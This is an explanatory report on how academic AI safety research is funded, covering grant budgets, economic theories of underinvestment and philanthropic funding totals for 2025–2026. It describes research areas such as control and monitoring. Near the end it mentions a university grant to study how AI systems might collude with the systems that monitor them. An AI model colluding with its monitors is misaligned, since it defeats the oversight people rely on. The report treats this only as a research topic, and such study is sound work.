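# Funding for academic AI safety research and the influence of company investment on research agendas

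## What academic AI safety research is and how it is paid for

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Academic AI safety research is done at universities rather than at companies, government institutes or independent non-profits. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger of machines far more intelligent than people, and then to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper turned their concern into five technical problems: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping systems from exploiting flaws in how they are rewarded, supervising work that is hard to check, trying new actions safely, and handling conditions unlike those in training.

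### The field and its questions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) maps the field with the help of more than 100 contributors from universities, companies, governments and civil society. This section uses its terms for the main branches below.

- Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend.
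- Robustness research tries to keep a system behaving as intended when it meets unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks.
- Evaluation measures what a system can do and what it tends to do, dangerous things included.
- Interpretability research looks inside a model to explain why it behaves as it does.
- Control covers ways to monitor a finished system and to step in when it misbehaves.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways in which people, or weaker systems, could supervise stronger ones.

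Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) contains the argument that alignment is not part of safety, because a system can do what its builders intend and still hurt people. A wider definition of safety produces a larger estimate of total funding.

Every branch has some open-ended questions, for which nobody can fix the method, duration or measure of success in advance, and this matters more for funding than the branch itself. One such question is how people could check the honesty of a system more capable than they are. Casper and colleagues define dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes". A researcher therefore first needs a way to identify those beliefs, which interpretability techniques can only sometimes suggest. One proposal is to have several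 capable systems debate one another in front of a weaker judge, but that might not work for systems beyond human ability. Another is to have other AI systems do the supervision, but nobody has verified that those systems are aligned. An applicant who wants to study this question cannot honestly promise a result by the third year of a grant.

A narrow project has a defined method, a short schedule and a result that someone can check at the end. The standard example is lowering a model's failure rate on one test set. The team chooses a model, a test and a baseline, trains a defence, and reports the new rate. Such work can be very good. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to later being taught that material as models protected by the usual post-training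 methods. It is still unknown which other capabilities filtering works for, and that question is much harder to turn into a well-defined proposal.

### What a laboratory's money pays for

Universities in the United States typically pay a professor's salary for the teaching year, and the professor raises most of the laboratory's other funding. In *What does a research grant pay for?*, Henley describes the grants he held as a professor at a large state university from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of computer science. Each grant came to a little under $100,000 a year, which covered the university's share, a fraction of a month of his salary, one graduate student, conference travel for the two of them, and a very small sum for user studies.

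The doctoral student is the largest expense. A doctoral research assistant at the University of North Carolina cost a grant $65,879 in 2023–24, according to UNC Computer Science's *Student Compensation* (2023). About $43,000 of this was pay, about $12,400 was tuition and fees, and the rest paid for health insurance and computer services. Costs have risen since and will keep rising. In *Planning Proposal Budgets*, Georgia Tech's College of Sciences tells applicants to request a stipend of $37,500 for 2026–27 and $45,500 for 2031–32.

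Grants also include indirect costs, or overhead, which cover buildings, equipment maintenance, IT and administration. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) explains that universities negotiate their overhead rates with the federal government and apply them to part of the direct costs. For the North Carolina student, tuition and fees are exempt, which leaves roughly $50,000 subject to overhead. At an illustrative rate of 50 percent, the university adds $25,000, bringing the student's total cost to the funder to about $91,000. At 15 percent, the total would be about $73,000, and the university would have to get the difference from elsewhere or do without it.

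The Trump administration tried to impose a 15 percent cap on indirect cost rates at four federal agencies. Universities and their associations won all four lawsuits, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates*. The President's budget request for 2027 still includes the idea, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, an association of behavioural and brain scientists. R&D World reported that Congress had also barred agencies from changing the indirect cost system, but only until 30 September 2026.

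A budget of this kind covers little compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. The North Carolina figures include $4,658 a year for computer services. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics with any access to graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run, typically have between one and eight, while company researchers may have thousands. A project that needs more compute must get it from outside the ordinary grant. The paper also reports that the average US computer science professor earns $113,000 a year, compared with $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta.

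Grants also often last only three years, and a US doctorate usually takes longer, so professors often admit students before knowing who will pay for their final years. Applying takes time too. In the 2015 competition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, a short first proposal was due on 1 March and a full proposal of up to 15 pages on 17 May. The institute planned to announce its awards around 1 July, for work starting on 1 September. Six months from first proposal to funding is quick. Some funders then pay only after the work is done. Under the terms in its *Grants*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones.

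Professors manage by combining grants from several funders. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, was one of the best-known people in the field. In 2016 he held about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from a US defence research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human Compatible AI 2016* lists these sums and says that most of the money was already committed or soon would be.

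### Who chooses the topic and who may publish

A project grant pays for work described in a proposal that has passed competitive review. Block funding goes to an institution to spend on research as it chooses, and person-based funding goes to a researcher without tying them to a particular project. Companies support university work through gifts, contracts, and credits for computing time or for the use of their models. These are the usual arrangements, though terms vary from one agreement to the next.

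| Kind of money | Who chooses the topic | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The researcher, within limits that the funder sets in its call for proposals | The researcher; some funders want open access |
| Block funding | The institution, which may leave the choice to its staff | The researcher |
| Person-based funding | The researcher, who can change direction midway | The researcher |
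| Company gift | The researcher, once the company has picked whom to support | The researcher |
| Company contract | Company and researcher, by negotiation | The researcher, often after the company has reviewed the text for confidential material |
| Compute credits | The researcher, within what the provider's machines and models allow | The researcher, subject to the provider's terms |

The table shows formal rights, which can give a misleading picture of a funder's influence. A company that makes a gift has no say over the resulting paper, but the researcher knows it can decline to give again. Applicants for a project grant choose their own topic, though they will read the funder's call closely first. Whether such pressures change what people study is an empirical question.

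### The money up to 2022

Academic work on AI safety had almost no dedicated funding before 2015. In January of that year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter signed by many leading AI researchers. Elon Musk then promised $10 million for research, and the institute invited applications and received nearly 300. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million for 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight.

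The Future of Life Institute has published two slightly different totals for its 2015 AI safety grants. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, which fits the $6 million planned from Musk's donation plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's largest private funder. The later summary in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million for the same 37 awards and does not explain the difference.

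Much of this work would not count as technical safety research today. In its 2015 call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview*, the Future of Life Institute expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the awards included $136,000 for a study of autonomous weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. If the money was divided as expected, technical work received about $3.5 million worldwide over three years.

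The institute meant to complement conventional funding by supporting research that would otherwise go undone because of its "long-term focus or its non-commercial, speculative or non-mainstream nature". It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the NSF or for corporate research budgets. So a funder was already acting in 2015 on the belief that ordinary sources leave open-ended safety questions unfunded.

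Open Philanthropy followed in 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. The foundation listed topics on which the centre "may focus", gave Russell's own priorities as a reason for the grant, and argued that a well-funded centre would draw more researchers into the field. In practice, the grant was close to block and person-based funding. It was large for the field, but its average of $1.1 million a year was less than Russell estimated the centre could spend, which was $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million annually. The foundation knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon. It added $200,000 over two years in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and renewed its main support in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year.

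For most of this period, the dedicated funding came from a few philanthropists. Governments began funding the research on a larger scale in 2023, and total funding grew quickly in 2025 and 2026.

### Three separate claims

Complaints about the field's funding usually combine three claims: money is short, companies shape the research agenda, and the design of grants narrows research. Each can be true without the others. If companies funded the field generously, money would not be short, but company influence could still be strong. A field funded by small philanthropic grants might be short of money but free of company influence. A well-funded field with no company money could still produce mostly narrow work if every grant lasted two years and tied payment to milestones.

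Good proposals that go unfunded are better evidence of a funding shortage than a gap between spending on safety and spending on capabilities, because one field can receive far less than another and still have enough for every good proposal. Casper and colleagues describe such a gap, writing that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Open Philanthropy reported evidence of unfunded proposals in the 2015 competition, where it judged that the $6 million available would not cover every promising application. It also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's poll of reviewers had led it to expect, so the estimated size of the shortage depended considerably on who assessed the proposals.

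Company influence means any effect of a company's money, staff, data or models on what others choose to study or publish. If researchers with company funding work on more commercially useful problems than their colleagues, the company may have picked people who already had those interests (a selection effect), or its money may have changed what they work on (a treatment effect). A simple comparison of funded and unfunded researchers cannot separate the two. Selection can also tilt a field by helping the favoured groups grow, even if no researcher changes topic.

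The claim about grant design concerns schedules, sums, criteria and reporting requirements, whoever the funder is. No AI company financed the 2015 competition, and its funder openly wanted speculative work. FLI nonetheless advised applicants to state what they would produce after each year, and reviewers were to weigh feasibility within the time frame. Musk's donation had to go out in equal parts over three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend the whole budget if any shorter project won. Many applicants agreed to stretch their projects to fit. Finalists also learned that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy spoke with several who were considering withdrawing because the money no longer seemed worth the effort. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. The foundation suspected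 that this partly explained why deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, was under-represented among the winners, but it did not ask the people who left.

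## Why economic theory predicts too little money for open-ended safety research

Companies pay for research when they expect to profit from it, but a discovery often earns its funder much less than it is worth to society. Richard Nelson built a theory of research funding on this difference in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow developed the argument in 1962. Both concluded that a market economy will spend too little on research. They expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which aims at understanding and has no specific application in view. Open-ended safety research is not always basic in this sense, but much of it produces results that anyone can use, which is the property the argument depends on.

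### Benefits that a company cannot keep

Nelson wrote that successful basic research projects "very often have practical value in many fields". *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) takes this as the starting point for its model. A company that works in one field can use only some of the applications of its research, and other firms get the rest. Nelson therefore expected companies with many lines of business to do more basic research than specialised ones. For instance, nylon came out of research on very large molecules that Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers do with no product in mind. The company reasoned that, with its broad range of chemical businesses, it would find some use for whatever he discovered.

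Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons for underinvestment in research: it is risky, its results are hard to own, and they cost almost nothing to reuse. A firm cannot insure itself against failed research, because insurance that paid out on failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A very large firm can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

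Information is hard to sell as property because a buyer cannot judge it before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterward. Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, a researcher discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge firms that use the metal, but no workable patent law would let the discoverer charge a second researcher who is prompted by the discovery to test chemically related metals. Basic research serves mostly as an input to further research, so the market rewards it least.

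A research result does the most good when everyone can use it for free, but a free result earns nothing for whoever paid for the research. If a firm charges for the result or keeps it secret, fewer people benefit.

In a hypothetical example, a company has one research team and two possible safety projects, each costing $4 million. The narrow project would reduce errors in the company's own product, with a total benefit of $10 million. The company would keep 80 percent of that, or $8 million, through higher sales, for a profit of $4 million. The open-ended project would look for a way to tell whether any AI model is being honest. Its expected total benefit is $60 million, but competitors, their customers and the public would receive nearly all of it. The company would keep 5 percent, or $3 million, and lose $1 million.

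The company picks the narrow project, although the open-ended one is worth $56 million to society after costs and the narrow one $6 million. The open-ended project would become the more profitable choice if the company kept more than about 13 percent of that project's benefit, or if an outside funder contributed a little over $5 million. A smaller subsidy of, say, $2 million would make the open-ended project profitable but still less profitable than the narrow one, so the company would not switch.

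Secrecy might also change the decision. Suppose the company could keep the honesty test secret and use it only on its own models, where it is worth $9 million. The profit would rise to $5 million and the company would do the research, but society would get $9 million of benefit out of a possible $60 million. Measuring only research spending would miss this shortfall.

Arrow found a bias towards modest improvements even where an inventor can charge everyone who uses an invention. The inventor can set a royalty equal to the whole saving if the invention lowers production costs slightly, but if it lowers them drastically, the most profitable royalty leaves room for a lower price, so consumers get some of the benefit. He concluded that optimal funding would require the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, to pay for research.

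### Safety work that pays

This argument implies that companies invest in research when they can keep the benefit, not that they neglect safety. Some safety work easily meets that condition. Business customers will stop paying for an AI system that deletes their files or invents figures in their accounts. Research that prevents these failures improves the product, so the company can recover the cost through sales.

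Customer trust is harder to turn into revenue. Customers learn from daily use whether a system is reliable, but they cannot easily tell whether it would deceive them in rare circumstances, so they have little basis for paying more for one that would not. A serious accident at one company may also frighten its competitors' customers. Each company then benefits from the precautions its competitors take and has some reason to let them pay for those precautions.

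Regulation can create a financial return on safety research that the market does not reward. If the law requires a company to show that a model has some property before selling it, the research needed to show this becomes a cost of entering the market. But the incentive covers only what the law requires. A company that must pass a particular test has good reason to study how to pass it and much less reason to study whether the test measures the right thing, which is usually the more open-ended question.

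Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents but a weaker one to prevent very large ones, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $10 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company's owners. Research that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to society and no more than $500 million to the owners. Even under strict liability, then, their incentive to fund it is at most a tenth of what it should be.

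Frontier AI companies' models are general-purpose, which favours more basic research because a single result can improve many products, as in Nelson's argument about broad firms. Akcigit and colleagues confirmed the pattern in France, where firms active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic questions. However, the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why firms spend their own money on basic research, and according to the AcaWiki summary *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, his answer rests on the idea of a very long-term investment. A company racing to release its next model may not be well placed to make such an investment.

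### When research belongs in a university

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assumed that a firm can own an idea completely, so that competitors get nothing for free. Universities are still necessary in their model, because scientists like to choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so.

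In the model, research is a line of stages, all of which must succeed before there is a product worth V. At each stage, a scientist studies the idea inherited from the previous stage and discovers which of two approaches she prefers. The practical approach advances the line with probability p, while the alternative never advances it. Nobody knows her preference beforehand, but with probability α she will prefer the practical approach.

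A university lets a scientist follow the approach she prefers. A firm cannot credibly promise to do so, because once it has hired her, its manager will want her on the practical approach and has the authority to insist, for instance by buying equipment that suits nothing else. With full freedom, she would accept a wage of R, the amount she could earn outside science. Having to follow the approach she likes less is as bad for her as losing z in pay, and she expects this to happen with probability 1 − α. The firm must therefore offer her R + (1 − α)z, where (1 − α)z is the wage premium for giving up freedom.

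Write Π for the value of completing the current stage, which equals V at the last stage and is smaller before it. The expected payoffs are then:

- in a firm, pΠ − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university, αpΠ − R

The firm has the higher payoff when pΠ, the expected value of practical work, is greater than z, the scientist's dislike of being told by a manager to do it. Because Π rises with each completed stage, a line of research should move from the university to the firm once and never return. Aghion and colleagues prove that this holds even if some stages are much harder than others.

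In an invented example, the final product is worth $4 million, and p and α are both one half. A scientist needs $100,000 a year to work with full freedom and values the burden of unwanted work at $400,000, so a university pays her $100,000 and a firm pays $300,000. There are three stages, each taking one scientist a year. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, because the value of completing a stage is the best payoff available at the next one.

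| Stage | Value of completing it | Payoff in a firm | Payoff in a university | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | $4,000,000 | $1,700,000 | $900,000 | Firm |
| Middle | $1,700,000 | $550,000 | $325,000 | Firm |
| First | $550,000 | −$25,000 | $37,500 | University |

A firm would lose money on the first stage, so nobody would begin without a university. But if the line of research needed an even earlier stage, completing that stage would be worth only $37,500, and a scientist's salary would exceed the expected return even at a university. In this model, some early research is therefore too far from any benefit to be worth funding, at least when the benefit is a product of known value.

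A stage that no firm would fund can be worthwhile at a university only if αz is greater than R. The example meets this condition comfortably, since αz is $200,000 and R is $100,000. Its firms pay three times the academic wage, which is close to the gap between company and professorial salaries that Klyman and colleagues reported. However, that gap may reflect competition for scarce skills more than the extra pay scientists want for giving up freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern of new biology PhDs with several job offers, in which pay differed by roughly 20 to 30 percent according to how much scientific freedom the job gave. With a premium of 25 percent, the condition holds only if α is above 0.8, so scientists would have to prefer the practical approach more than four times in five.

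This makes the case for universities look considerably weaker, but the economists offer several replies. A comparison of job offers leaves out scientists who would never work for a company, so the observed premium is too low for the profession as a whole. Firms must also pay managers to direct the scientists. The most important reply is that the alternative approach may not be a waste of time.

In an extended version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes opens new lines of research. A scientist hired to lower an AI model's failure rate on an honesty test might become more interested in what the AI model represents internally, and leave the failure rate unchanged. The firm will not fund this new line, because it is too far from producing revenue to justify company wages. The condition for moving a stage into a firm becomes stricter, because pΠ must now exceed z plus the expected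 value of the new lines. In the numerical example, pΠ at the middle stage is $850,000 and z is $400,000, so that stage belongs in a university if the alternative approach yields new lines worth more than $450,000 on average.

Moving research into firms too early can also reduce the chance that it succeeds. Aghion and colleagues show this in a separate version of the model, in which several scientists can work independently on the same stage. Their example has eight stages and assumes, for simplicity, that academic scientists cost nothing. The whole line succeeds with probability 0.078 if the first three stages take place in universities, but only 0.044 if a firm takes over after the first stage. At the second stage, the firm finds it worth hiring only about two scientists and has a 20 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent in universities.

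Companies give some scientists more freedom than the basic model predicts. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which reportedly let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. They explain this by assuming that a manager must spend effort to learn which approach is practical, and will not always do so when the payoff is distant. As a project nears the market, the manager has more reason to learn and to intervene. A company research group could therefore have independence for years and lose it once its work became important to a product.

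The model fits AI imperfectly. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* points out that basic and applied research overlap in this field. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, as basic research, and companies put it into their own models almost at once. Brookings therefore doubts that universities will do the basic research and companies will commercialise it. But the transformer was close to producing revenue, so under the model a company could be expected to pay for it. The model leaves universities the questions with a long and uncertain route to any product, whether they look basic or applied.

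Safety research has both the distance problem and Arrow's ownership problem. Suppose the firm in the numerical example can keep only a quarter of the $4 million, because the result protects the public as well as the firm's customers. It will still carry out the last stage, for an expected profit of $200,000, but the middle stage will lose money. If it can keep less than 15 percent, it will not carry out any stage.

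### Six explanations and their predictions

Nelson later found this style of argument too narrow. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he still endorsed most of his original paper but objected to treating universities merely as a response to market failure. He argued that explaining what universities do requires studying how scientific communities work, not just knowing what markets do badly. A shortage of open-ended academic safety research could have at least six explanations, and only the first comes directly from the theory of 1959 and 1962.

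Nelson and Arrow argued that companies spend too little on research because they cannot capture all of its benefits. The argument also applies to governments, though less strongly, because a country that pays for a safety method receives only part of a benefit that the whole world shares. Philanthropists who care about everyone's safety should be the least affected.

Brookings argues that companies are increasingly able to set the direction of AI research, partly because performance on well-known benchmarks affects what researchers try next.

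Some questions require seeing a frontier model's internal workings or using a large amount of computing power, and companies have better access to both than academics do. Academics who can get neither may choose questions they can answer with small models, even if nobody at a company intends this.

A review panel that must defend its decisions may prefer a proposal that is certain to produce something. Arrow noted his colleague Charles Hitch's argument that government funding is biased against risky invention, so public money may reproduce the problem it is supposed to solve.

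Researchers may never propose open-ended projects because they need publications before their next job or promotion. Aghion and colleagues favour mild incentives in universities, which can nudge scientists towards useful work while leaving freedom to those who value it most. They also ask whether rewarding citations produces fads, since citations are a noisy measure of a contribution's value.

Research needs supervisors and trained students, and companies compete for both. If a shortage of these people limits research, a sudden increase in funding will mostly raise salaries or support weaker projects. FLI's 2015 competition drew fewer very strong proposals than expected, which gives this explanation some initial plausibility.

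| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that funders cannot capture | Companies spend on safety problems in their own products and little on methods that rivals could copy; philanthropists and governments pay for most open-ended work | Companies fund and share general methods as readily as product-specific ones |
| Company influence | The same researchers move towards a company's interests after receiving its support | The difference in topics existed before the support began |
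| Better access to models and compute | Academics take up new questions when they gain access, even with no extra money for staff | Topics stay the same after access improves |
| Reviewers' caution | Open-ended proposals arrive but receive lower scores than narrow ones of equal merit, including from funders without company ties | Reviewers score both kinds alike, or hardly anybody submits open-ended proposals |
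| Academic career incentives | Researchers with secure jobs or long, flexible funding choose more open-ended questions | Security and flexible funding make no difference to their choices |
| Too few people able to use more money | Funders cannot find enough strong proposals, and extra money raises pay more than it raises the amount of good research | Funders turn down many strong proposals from teams that are ready to start |

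Several explanations can be true at once, and a single observation often fits most of them. If a survey of academic papers found mostly small, well-defined safety projects, the cause could be company influence, reviewers rejecting bolder work, a lack of compute, or worries about tenure. The survey would not be evidence for one of these over another. A study that follows the same researchers before and after a change in their funding or access can distinguish between them much better.

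A shortage of qualified people may itself result from earlier underfunding, because professors who had no money for students ten years ago did not train the supervisors needed now. In that case, more funding could produce little in its first two years but a good deal in its tenth. A field's inability to absorb a large sum today is therefore weak evidence that it has enough money in the long run.

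These problems also need different remedies. If companies underfund research because they cannot capture its benefits, an outside funder can pay for it. More money might only fund more narrow projects if cautious reviewers distribute it or if it goes to academics who must publish quickly. And if researchers mainly lack access to frontier models, a larger salary budget will not help them much.

### What theory leaves unmeasured

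None of these arguments shows how large any effect is. The invented company above kept 5 percent of the benefit from open-ended work, and a different figure would have reversed its choice. Economists can derive the direction of a bias from assumptions about ownership and wages, but they need data to determine its size and sometimes its direction. Akcigit and colleagues show that their model can produce too much or too little research of each type, depending on the input values.

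Using data on French firms from 2000–2006, they estimated that firms ignore 68 percent of the benefits that their basic research creates for other industries. Total research spending was still not far below its best level. The main loss came from firms doing too little basic research and too much applied research. A uniform subsidy would worsen the excess of applied research, and the best policy in the model covered 49 percent of the cost of basic research and 11 percent of the cost of applied research. This supports the idea that a field can have enough money overall and still spend it on the wrong questions. But the figures come from a model of French industry some two decades ago and cannot be transferred to AI safety.

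*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, tests the stage model in mouse genetics, where the model predicts that company researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. A similar test in AI safety would need a way to judge how far a project is from a product, and patents would be a poor guide for work that researchers publish openly.

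The best level of funding for safety research is also hard to calculate. The models all assume that someone can assign a probability and a value to success. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had both underrated how hard this is, because in many real cases the people involved had not even imagined the path that research eventually took. A funder deciding whether to support research on how people could check the honesty of a system more capable than themselves does not know the odds of finding an answer, and most of the benefit would be avoided accidents, which have no market price.

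## What funding records show about the size of the gap

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. Philanthropists gave about $500 million to AI safety that year, or roughly $1 for every $800 the companies spent. Perhaps $40 million of that paid for technical research at universities.

Companies publish their capital spending in audited accounts. AI safety has no equivalent record for the whole field, so estimates of its total funding rely on funders' announcements, public grant lists and a good deal of guesswork.

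| Money | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | More than $400 billion | Company accounts; includes some spending unrelated to AI |
| NSF budget, all fields | Fiscal year 2026 | $8.75 billion | Appropriation by Congress |
| US federal money for the use of AI in science | Announced July 2026 | $5 billion | Pledge; overlaps with the NSF's budget |
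| Philanthropic grants for AI safety | 2025 | About $500 million | Funders' figures and estimates |
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety | 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Mostly plans and extrapolations |
| University share of philanthropic grants, technical research only | 2025 | About $40 million | Extrapolation from a small sample |
| University share, with research on AI governance and trends | 2025 | About $150 million | Extrapolation from the same sample |

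Neither government figure is a budget for AI safety, or even for AI research. The NSF funds work across most of science, and the $5 billion is for applying AI to scientific problems. That money will come from the existing budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

Capital spending is also a poor benchmark for safety research funding. Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay to use them, while safety projects mostly need people and a modest amount of computing.

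Some money belongs in more than one category. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, its Alignment Project combines public funds with contributions from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund as combining more than $10 million from AI developers and philanthropists.

### A few donors supply most of the philanthropy

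Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

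A commitment can cover several years, as the foundation's five-year grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley did. Grantees may therefore spend much less than $1 billion in 2026.

The other funders are far smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million, and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to 27 projects. Manifund, an open platform for small grants, distributed about $6 million. Together with Coefficient's own figure, these add up to about $490 million. An outside count of Coefficient's public grants is closer to $400 million, which would raise the total to about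 $540 million.

Several of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to organisations that then make their own grants. The 2026 total is even less certain because Longview's share, about $350 million, depends on the second half of the year matching an unusually strong first half.

Another $250 million of the 2026 total is an outside guess at how much the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give. The foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025. By August 2026 it had announced $130 million in grants, and it planned to give $1 billion across all its causes during the year. Its AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models, so the amount spent on AI safety could be much smaller than $250 million. Leaving the foundation out lowers the expected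 total to about $1.5 billion. The foundation's money is also hard to classify, because it is a charity whose wealth depends on the success of an AI company.

Coefficient Giving supplied between 70 and 75 percent of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient has been trying to attract more donors, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, out of roughly $1 billion across all causes. If its AI safety grants had the same mix of donors as its other grants, Moskovitz and Tuna paid for more than half of all philanthropic AI safety grants that year.

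This concentration makes the field vulnerable if one donor loses money or changes its mind. The FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt that November, and many grantees had to return money they had received after 11 August. Smaller funders also change. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund recently replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to individuals and new projects.

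It also means that a few grantmakers can shape the agenda even where no company is involved. A professor whose idea does not appeal to Coefficient's staff has few other places to ask for enough money to support a laboratory.

### The share that reaches universities

Funders' totals rarely separate universities from other grantees, but grant lists include recipients' names. One list from Open Philanthropy contains 25 grants under the heading of advanced AI or global catastrophic risks, most or all apparently from early 2025. The 24 grants with listed amounts total $27.9 million.

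Universities were the named recipients of six grants with stated amounts, which total $11.4 million, or 41 percent of the money on the list. Most of this came from two grants, $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and $3.6 million for research on AI trends and impacts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Judging by their titles, neither is for technical safety research. The other four grants, one to Texas, one to Illinois and two for projects at Berkeley, total $2.4 million, or 9 percent of the money on the list.

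Some grants for academic work list a person or a non-profit as the recipient instead of a university. The foundation gave $680,000 for research on AI benchmarks to Daniel Kang, a professor at the University of Illinois, and $59,400 to a non-profit to support a Berkeley laboratory. Counting both grants raises the academic share to 11 percent.

The percentage for universities is low largely because much of the money went to policy groups, forecasting organisations and training programmes. Only about $5.5 million, a fifth of the total, paid for technical research, the training of technical researchers or tests of AI models. Universities received 43 percent of that, which suggests they compete fairly well for technical grants.

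Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025. Applying the 9 percent share for technical research at universities gives $30 million, and applying the 41 percent share for university work of all kinds gives $143 million. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, so adding its $10 million brings the estimates to about $40 million and $150 million.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The list covers only about 8 percent of the year's commitments, so a single grant can change the result. If the Texas grant with no stated amount were worth $1 million, the 9 percent would become 12. The list also includes policy work that Coefficient's $351 million appears to leave out, so 9 percent is probably too low for the technical part. The funder's main call for technical safety research in 2025 provides a rough check. Open Philanthropy (2025) expected to spend about $40 million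 on it. If universities won 43 percent of that, they received $17 million from this one call, so $30 million from all the foundation's grants looks plausible.

A doctoral student costs a funder $91,000 a year, so $40 million would support about 440 students for a year if spent on nothing else.

Individual universities receive small sums. Ohio State's *Event Recap* reports that Coefficient awarded the university's faculty over $800,000 for research on subjects such as how AI systems might collude with the systems that monitor them. That is enough for nearly nine student-years. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 to establish a laboratory between 2021 and 2025. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation outside the universities, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 alone, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*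 (2026). That is about as much as Coefficient may have given to technical research at all universities together. FAR.AI's main supporters included Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences.

### The National Science Foundation

The NSF matters to academic AI safety mainly as a source of general research money. Very little of its budget is labelled as safety funding. Its dedicated programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had about $10 million a year, some of it from Open Philanthropy. But it provides about a quarter of federal support for research at US universities, and its ordinary computer science grants pay for many of the students and professors who might work on safety.

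For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave the National Science Foundation $8.75 billion and rejected a White House request to cut it by 57 percent. Joel Widder has spent much of his career arguing for the agency's budget. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), he calculates that the $8.75 billion buys almost exactly what the agency's budget bought in 2006, and about 14 percent less than at its peak in 2020.

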